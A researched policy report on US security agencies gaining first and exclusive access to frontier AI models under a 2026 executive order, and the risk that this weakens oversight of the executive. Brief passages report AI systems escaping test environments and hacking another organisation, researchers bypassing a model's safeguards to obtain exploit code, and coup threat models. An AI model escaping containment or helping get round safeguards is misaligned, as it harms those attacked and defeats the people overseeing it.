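# Executive access to frontier AI models held by security agencies

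## What privileged executive access is and why it might matter

Privileged executive access is the use of the most capable AI models by a government's executive branch before others receive them, or in versions that nobody else receives. The executive branch is the part of government that a president or prime minister runs, including the armed forces and intelligence services, as opposed to the legislature and the courts. Such access tends to arise when a defence or intelligence agency takes on testing new models, because the agency must run a model to test it and can then use it for other work too.

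The main case is the United States, where President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary scheme for showing new models to federal agencies before release, with a leading role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic-spying service. The agencies have serious reasons to want early access, since recent models can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and banks depend on. The political worry is that an executive with better AI than Congress, the judges and the opposition might become hard to supervise and, in time, hard to vote out.

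### Frontier models and the months before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy, makes this point in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American companies with a clear lead.

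Before selling a model, developers add safeguards, which are training and filters that make the model refuse or redirect dangerous requests. Versions without these safeguards exist inside the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the "helpful-only" models that employees of AI companies use, which have few such restrictions, and cites OpenAI's statement that it trains some research models to answer even when the answer is unsafe. An insider can therefore get a working answer to a request that the customer version of the same model would refuse.

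Insiders also get new models before the public does. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 3.5 between January and March 2024 but didn't release it until June, and that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but had still not released it in April 2025. Fear of misuse can lengthen the delay. Anyone outside the company who gets access during those months can use a model that the rest of the country can't.

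### Custody, first access and exclusive access

Security-agency custody means that a defence or intelligence body tests frontier models, holds them or controls their release. For example, a company might bring an unreleased model to the NSA, whose analysts run secret tests of its hacking ability and tell the company whether it exceeds a danger threshold.

A civilian office can do similar work. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That same month, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) noted. The choice has a limited effect on independence because the Commerce Department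 is also part of the executive. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a request that officials at the department's AI centre report informally to a White House office. Using a spy agency does add secrecy, because its tests, its results and its own uses of a model are classified by default.

First access is the use of a model before other parties receive it. Suppose an agency gets a model on 1 May, a few selected companies get it on 31 May, and it goes on public sale in July. Through most of May the agency is the only outside user. Access can also differ between agencies of the same government. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from public release because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and Commerce's testing institute had the model, while the agency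 that defends civilian government networks did not.

Exclusive access is the use of a model, or a version of it, that other parties do not receive. An agency would have it if it kept a copy without the hacking filters while the company sold only the filtered one. Paired versions already exist. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. If an agency were the only holder of Mythos 5, it would have exclusive access. The head start from first access ends when the model is released, but exclusive access has no set end date.

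### What the checks on the executive run on

The US Constitution divides power so that no one who holds it goes unsupervised. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a description of how the three branches "share and constrain each other's authority". Congress writes the laws, approves spending and can call officials to account. Courts decide whether officials have acted lawfully. Voters can replace the people in charge through elections.

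Congressional, judicial and electoral checks on the executive all require information and skilled labour. A congressional committee has to learn that a programme exists before it can ask about it, and then it needs staff who can read technical documents and notice what is missing. A judge relies on the parties to produce evidence and argue over it. Voters rely on reporters and rival candidates, and those candidates need researchers who can answer the government's claims before polling day.

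Classified work is hard to oversee. The law professor Ashley Deeks counts Congress and the courts as the two primary means of overseeing it, but called them imperfect and reactive in a 2026 lecture that Carnegie Mellon University wrote up. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she adds executive-branch lawyers, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and whistleblowers to the list. The first black box is national security secrecy, and the second, inside it, is an AI system whose workings even its users cannot follow. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, she argues that AI tools also shift power from agency lawyers to engineers, which would weaken a check that operates before any outsider hears of a decision.

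Labour has also restrained presidents in a more basic way, by limiting how much they can get done. Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, argues that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). If he is right, a president who can suddenly get far more done has escaped a limit that was never written into law, and Congress cannot restore it just by passing another reporting requirement.

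### The information gap and the capability gap

Overseers can fall behind the executive on each of the two things they need. The information gap is the difference between what the executive and other institutions know about a model and its uses. The capability gap is the difference between the AI that the executive and other institutions can use.

The information gap is already visible in the United States. The government finished the rules of its testing scheme in August 2026, and a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not released them. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules cover and who may read them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a test of whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could say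 what brings a model under the scheme. The civilian side of government may also be publishing less. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responds to reports that the Commerce Department's centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Closing either the information gap or the capability gap would leave the other open. If the NSA gave the congressional intelligence committees every test result and a full log of every use, the committees would have the facts, but they would have to work through perhaps a million lines of records with weaker tools than the NSA's analysts have. If every congressional office instead received the same model at the same time as the NSA, staff could work as fast as the agency's people but still wouldn't know what the agency had asked the model to do. Davidson and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers share information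 about what models can do and how the company is using its computing power, and separately that they share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties.

Two users of the same model can have different capabilities, because results also depend on how much computing power each can use per question. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% with more computation per problem. A committee with the same model as the NSA but a hundredth of the computing budget would get worse answers on hard problems.

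### The argument in five steps

The case for concern is a chain:

1. A security agency gains custody of frontier models.
2. Custody gives the executive first or exclusive access to them.
3. Secrecy keeps everyone else from knowing what the models can do and how the executive uses them.
4. The executive therefore out-thinks and outworks its overseers. It finds more legal openings, drafts more policy and prepares better answers than they have the means to examine.
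5. Those in office use that lead to stay there. The usual word for this is entrenchment: office-holders making themselves hard to remove by elections, courts or legislatures.

Documents and testimony can in principle establish whether custody, access and secrecy currently exist. In the United States in late 2026, each exists in part.

Custody is incomplete because the scheme is formally voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security published the argument that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. Conner replies, in effect, that companies that have watched the government punish a competitor do not feel free to decline. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

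It is harder to establish whether agencies that hold a model for testing also use it in their other work. Defense One (2026) has described how spy offices use AI daily and the NSA's part in carrying out the testing order. The NSA is therefore both a user and a tester of AI, but this is not evidence that its analysts use models received for testing for other purposes. Access can also lapse. Parts of the NSA lost the use of Mythos 5 in June 2026 during a supply chain dispute between the government and Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026).

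Secrecy has the firmest support of the three, at least for the scheme's rules. It is also a choice, since a government can see a model early without hiding the terms. Louise Marie Hurel points out in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the European Union's AI Office can also require access to models, but under a published law, whereas the American threshold is classified.

The claims about outworking overseers and staying in office are predictions. The fullest statement of the danger, a report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues, concerns systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025 they wrote that this was well beyond existing AI. Models have improved a great deal since, so such systems are less remote, but that progress does not show that a few weeks' lead would bring political power.

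Any step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. An agency might test a model on an isolated machine and hand it back. It might use the model and tell the intelligence committees everything. It might keep its use secret but gain little, because its head start was short or its staff used the model badly. An administration might gain a great deal, use that advantage to repair government networks, and lose the next election. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance. That figure is only an illustration, and it understates the reasons for concern in one respect, because an executive that has outpaced its overseers lacks working oversight even if it never tries to entrench itself.

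### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Few writers defend all five steps in that order; most defend only part of the argument or a more dramatic version of it. Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as one of three risk factors for a seizure of power, and expect that heads of state could demand it on national-security grounds. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, foresees AI concentrating power in the presidency, and his abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists propaganda and weaker national-security oversight among the ways this could happen. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, warn about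 the executive's own use of frontier AI, a risk that would remain even if everyone else had the same models. Conner gives the most concrete electoral example, a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee an early model before an election and gives the Democrats nothing.

Most of the doubts concern single steps in the argument, and several come from people who also make it. Conner allows that the government's restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Hurel, who dislikes the secrecy, also questions how valuable the access is. She thinks tests before release reveal little about a model's usefulness in a real operation, that tooling and operator skill matter a lot, and that openly downloadable models have closed much of the gap with frontier models. Katzke and Futerman argue that if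 AI improves gradually, the gains will probably spread before any one country pulls far ahead. The same reasoning would shrink an executive's lead over its own legislature. Davidson and colleagues say the number of frontier developers might grow because of cheap imitation, theft of models and rising profits, though they judge these weaker than the pressures towards concentration.

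## The case for giving security agencies early access

The main argument for early access is that defenders often need more time than attackers. An AI model that can find software flaws will find them as readily for an attacker as for a defender. The attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every machine. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker will often be ready first. Supporters of early access therefore want the people who protect important networks to start weeks or months ahead.

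Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed Washington in April 2026, made this argument urgent. It found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across the major operating systems and browsers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Defenders with early access used it. Mozilla reportedly fixed some 270 bugs in its Firefox browser with help from Mythos Preview and other models, according to Uren (2026) in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Safeguards offer limited protection once a model is on sale. Uren also describes a Google report on state and criminal hackers who register accounts automatically, cycle through free trials and get round the models' refusals, though Google did not make clear how well these methods work.

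### Why a spy agency

The need to patch first is a reason to give someone in government early access to a model, but not specifically the NSA. Supporters favor the NSA because of what its staff know. The agency breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's own, so its analysts have learned from classified work how foreign hackers operate. A tester without that knowledge can show that a model breaks into a certain kind of server, but can't tell whether foreign spies already do the same without AI.

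Some tests also require access to secrets. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Adler was arguing for greater use of the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so he evidently thinks a civilian office could do this work.

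Reporters have heard opposite accounts of which agency has the staff to test top AI models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and the people to probe those models for dangers. Some of Gold's sources said only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate matters. CAISI had roughly 30 people and less than $15 million a year. Tens of thousands work at the compound that houses the NSA, but neither reporter gives the number who evaluate AI models. The case for the NSA is strongest for hacking and codebreaking. Uren points out that AI companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's field.

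The agencies' secure facilities are another advantage. Their classified networks never connect to the public internet, which helps contain models that might break out of a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation, and Gold reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. But the agencies can only test a model on these networks if they have enough chips to run it, and they were short of them. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the shortage hampered the CIA and the NSA in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. The White House had approved $9 billion, but Congress still had to approve it, and the data centres would take a long time to build even after that.

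Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agencies, also supports early access. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quotes him telling a security conference in May that the NSA is "where our real computational brains are" and that it would be "insane" not to make sure it had the most capable hacking tools. He also thought that the Commerce Department should have a role and that people across the government should be looking at what the models can do.

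Himes's support carries weight because he belongs to the opposition and has no obvious interest in a stronger Trump administration. But he was talking about the NSA having the tools, which goes further than letting it run tests. He did not say that anyone else should go without them.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

Himes spoke during a dispute inside the administration over who should evaluate new models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected because CAISI was already doing this work. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in The Washington Post, reported the dispute and quoted an insider who called it a "knife fight".

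Security officials argued that a model with Mythos's ability to find and exploit flaws was a matter for intelligence agencies. Some people in those agencies also wanted testing to be mandatory, according to extracts from the Post's report in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The Post's reporters noted that Commerce had promoted a pro-industry strategy, so moving testing to the spy agencies could bring closer scrutiny. This may be the best argument against leaving testing to Commerce, since a department that exists to help American companies sell things has a reason to go easy on them.

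Commerce officials answered that CAISI had a robust evaluation system and the specialists to run it. The Next Web reported that they also feared that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A third group of aides thought that any regulation would slow American companies.

Companies have not stopped cooperating. Later in the year, at least three took some of their most sensitive findings to the NSA. But this is weak evidence of trust if Conner is right that companies feel they have little freedom to refuse.

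Commerce lost influence over AI testing after May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Three new deals in May gave CAISI access to the models of all the leading American developers. Within days the White House told CAISI to delete the announcement of the new deals. According to Gold, it also told CAISI's staff to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the halt to public reports would apply while officials implemented the June order. In August, Gold reported that people in the administration were still arguing about which agency should do the testing.

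Uren argues that intelligence agencies should help assess models wherever they have special skill, but should not be in charge of the assessment, because AI affects far more than security. The arguments on each side fit that division fairly well. The security officials had good reasons to include the NSA in tests of hacking ability, but those reasons do not apply to other tests.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

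The clearest example of the benefits and drawbacks of early access is the discovery of weaknesses in some internet encryption, which Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses independently while testing unreleased models. Encryption scrambles messages and payments so that only someone with the right key can read them, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users have to change to different methods. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

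VandeHei gives the fullest account of what happened in private. From the summer onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several models.

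The public learned of the matter in a confusing order. On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Two days later the NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

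None of these bodies said which methods the discoveries affected. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use, and outside experts tried to work out from that list which ones were affected. NIST (2026), the Commerce Department institute that sets civilian encryption standards, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged a faster transition, but it gave no details either. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

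The companies had somewhere to take a dangerous finding, and the people who received it understood cryptography. The NSA then told the public sooner than the companies expected. An early warning is especially valuable here because, as the NSA explained, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Each month of delay increases the amount they will be able to read.

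The harm came from how few people knew. If VandeHei's dates are right, a hospital or a state election office spent months buying equipment without knowing what the NSA knew. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, a large internet-services company, confirming that it was briefed, so some people outside the government and the developers did know. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and they know which methods are weak, while everyone else has to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week, shares in security companies soared, and even experts struggled to judge the danger.

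The NSA both protects American encryption and breaks other people's, so a weakness it should report in its first role is an asset in its second. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He says that only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers, but he argues that this process leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

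According to the public account, the companies ran the models, found the weaknesses and reported them, none of which required the NSA to hold the models. The episode is therefore good evidence for a confidential channel between AI companies and government codebreakers, but much weaker evidence for giving the codebreakers the models.

### The alternative is access for company executives alone

In the encryption case, company employees were the first to know. Without government access, they would have been the only ones, which is the basis of the best political argument for giving the government access. Even if spy agencies can't use a new model, its developer's staff and executives still can.

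*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the dangers of "internal deployment", which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their best systems for AI research, where skilled labour is scarcest and most valuable. A company that does this improves its next system faster and pulls further ahead of its rivals. It then has less reason to sell access, and may keep some systems to itself for their whole working lives. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gather power this way without anyone outside noticing, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

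Government access has real attractions compared with letting companies police themselves. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an official with a security clearance can look into a company from outside. But Stix and colleagues propose a remedy narrower than government custody, in which companies would tell selected agencies what their internal systems can do, how they tested them and what safety measures they use. An official can read such a report without running the model. Stix and colleagues also note that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project.

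Giving the executive branch a copy adds a second privileged user alongside the AI company. The two may restrain each other. In May, for instance, officials said that Anthropic's planned contract with the NSA would bar the use of its model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the two may also find it convenient to cooperate, and the government can arrest people, audit them and listen to their calls, which no AI company can lawfully do. Congress and the courts gain nothing unless somebody tells them what the agency learns.

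### Testing, using and keeping others out

The arguments for early access are usually made together, but they justify different things. The case for letting security officials test a model before release is very strong, because their agencies have skilled staff, knowledge of foreign hackers and isolated networks, and because companies need a check on them. To test a model, officials need to run it for a limited time and report what they find. They do not need to keep it afterwards or work alone, and Gold reports that the NSA already works with CAISI.

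The need to patch supports defensive operational use, because defenders have to run the model on their own networks, perhaps for months. But an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it for repair or keep it as a way into foreign computers, and it cannot fully do both. Himes's argument about hacking tools and the argument about patching can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same flaw. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access without any power to block a release. Such a plan would give agencies time for repairs and spying, but it could not keep a dangerous model off the market.

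The case for keeping others out is weaker. The patching argument justifies delaying public sale only until the repairs are in place. It also supports early access for other defenders, since banks, hospitals, courts and Congress all have networks to repair. The risk of theft is a reason to have few copies and guard them well, and it applies equally to the NSA's copy. There are good reasons not to publish a working method of breaking encryption, but they do not justify hiding the discovery's existence from a congressional committee.

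A version without safeguards is the hardest case. If it would help anyone attack a power grid, it may never be safe to release to the public. But that danger is a poor reason to withhold it from cleared staff of the committees that supervise the NSA.

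## How the United States gave its security agencies the first look

President Trump signed the executive order on AI testing on 2 June 2026, twelve days after rejecting an earlier version. Its testing scheme is in section 3. By the end of June, the administration had also forced two models off the market and asked another company to hold back a release, using means not included in section 3. The order therefore explains only part of the government's influence over new models.

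### The procedure in section 3

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to set up the procedure. In the text that the White House published, it has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
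2. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including CISA's director and the National Cyber Director. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

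The 30 days cover only the period before a model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the government could get it much more than a month before the public.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was excellent at persuasion or biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. But this does little to narrow what the government receives, because frontier models are general-purpose. An agency that gets a model because it hacks well also gets its skill at legal drafting and political analysis. The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality and use, but leaves the agencies and developers to decide what those requirements are.

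Developers can choose not to take part in the program, but their models may be tested anyway. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards. The label creates no duties under the order itself.

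The scheme is called voluntary because the last clause of section 3 rules out reading that section as allowing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. But the clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers departments already have under other laws.

Congress and the courts have no role in the procedure. Nobody has to tell a congressional committee how many models the agencies received or what they did with them. Section 5 includes a clause, standard in executive orders, that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If the NSA kept a model for a 31st day, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

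### From 90 days to 30

The version Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days. White House cyber officials described it to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that week, people familiar with the briefing told The Information. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours before the ceremony. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

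David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly led the opposition. When the new version appeared, he called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR. The firm found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President Vance's lawyer, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but ultimately lost, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

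Cooksey is right about the structure, since the government still sets the threshold and helps choose the partners. But the change cut the executive's maximum head start over the trusted partners by two-thirds. Trump and Sacks both gave commercial reasons for the change, and concern about executive power played no visible part. A president could restore the 90 days by signing another order.

### The directive of 12 June

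Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy, Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). His authority came from export-control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

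The letter gave no details about the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and cited them in its own defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not responded seriously when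 Amazon raised the matter. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so outsiders have little basis for judging him.

The ban ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they numbered more than 100 and included federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

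Anthropic wrote that, even with the controls gone, it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help with the tests and significant computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company announced the expansion on the day the controls ended. The promise is also wider than the order, because it covers any model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, whether or not the model can hack.

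These events are unusually well documented. Reporters saw both of Lutnick's letters, a Commerce spokesman commented on the record, and Anthropic published its own account. The licence requirement doesn't formally contradict the order's promise of no licensing, because Lutnick used a different law. But in practice, Anthropic needed a licence to supply its best models ten days after the president said he had no plan to require one.

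### Who chooses the recipients

OpenAI received a request rather than a directive. On 25 June a source told Axios that two White House offices had asked the company to release its GPT-5.6 model at first only to a few government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI confirmed in a statement that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and said it had shared the names with officials (quoted in Conner's Center for American Progress article). The statement does not make clear whether officials chose the partners or were only told who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light".

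On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves through their programmes for security partners, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and said that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The official and CNBC's sources could both be right, because the official was talking about approving releases, while the sources described approving recipients. Lutnick's annex proves that the government approved recipients at least once, but the claim that it does so routinely still rests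 on unnamed sources.

The role of a programme called Gold Eagle is less certain. The June order called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes, and the White House launched Gold Eagle for this purpose in July. CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which partners get new models, but Quartz (2026) attributes that claim to one unnamed person, and the order does not give the clearinghouse that role.

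Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the scheme's unpublished August rules, citing people briefed at the White House. By their account, the rules apply only to closed models, which people can use through the developer but cannot download. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but the rules define neither term clearly. Since "national-security risks" could include much more than hacking, the unpublished rules may apply more broadly than the public order.

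The same people described some real protections. During the 30 days, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. An inspector general or a committee could check those logs, if they could obtain them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form, which would tend to shorten the government's head start and let its testers work with something closer to the version customers will use.

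The sources could not say who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. Membership was one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America by September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The order's stated purpose for early access is to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. That would make it awkward to justify giving early access to only one party's national committee, as in Conner's hypothetical. But it would do little to prevent this, because the list is secret and nobody has a right to challenge it.

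### A larger part for the intelligence agencies

At a public event on 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke of wanting access to "all the models". That is broader than the order's scheme, which covers only models above the hacking threshold. A separate national-security directive from June may explain the difference. According to Defense One, it required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

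Defense One also notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. A company can generally cut off a customer of its own service, but it may have much less control over a copy on a government network. Kosiba's remarks are good evidence of what the NSA wants, but he did not name any companies or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model.

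In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of federal AI policy more generally. Clayton leads the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. A week earlier he had announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves.

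The appointment's effect on access is unclear. Trump described a coordinating body but did not say it would have any power over models. The appointment puts the official who oversees the spy agencies at the head of the federal effort on AI, months after those agencies and the Commerce Department fought over testing.

In December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but called the government's approach smart. He thought it had almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

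If he is right, the scheme now gives the government a power that the order expressly does not create. But he gives no source for the claim and doesn't identify the models, the companies or the dates. "Rejected" could mean that an official forbade a release, or that the NSA raised a concern and the company chose to wait. Some of the "several" might be cases that are already public, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His claim is believable because it fits well with what happened in June and July, but no document confirms it.

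### How voluntary the scheme is

A company can legally decline to take part, but the government has several ways to hurt one that does. Export controls are the most powerful, since every leading developer has foreign customers and presumably foreign staff. The government is also a large customer. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August AI companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts.

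Anthropic is particularly exposed. It relies heavily on federal contracts and had filed to go public at a time when investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Investors would hesitate to buy into a company whose main product the government might switch off.

Anthropic had also been in a long fight with the Pentagon. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The paper also mentions suspicions that the feud influenced the June directive. Allies of the administration deny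 that it did.

Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Fable had been on sale for three days when the directive arrived, so the requests presumably came in that time or just before. If the report is accurate, the administration used the law after its requests met resistance, which would support Conner's view that companies do not feel free to decline. Hurel makes the general point in her RUSI article that a government can command what companies now offer voluntarily.

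However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the June directive cannot have started that cooperation. The same source said that officials intervened because of what the model could do, and would treat any equally capable model the same way. Hurel notes that companies also have a reason to take part, because giving the government early access can help them win contracts. The rules reportedly exempt open models, so a company could avoid the scheme by publishing its model for anyone to download, but it would then be giving away its main product.

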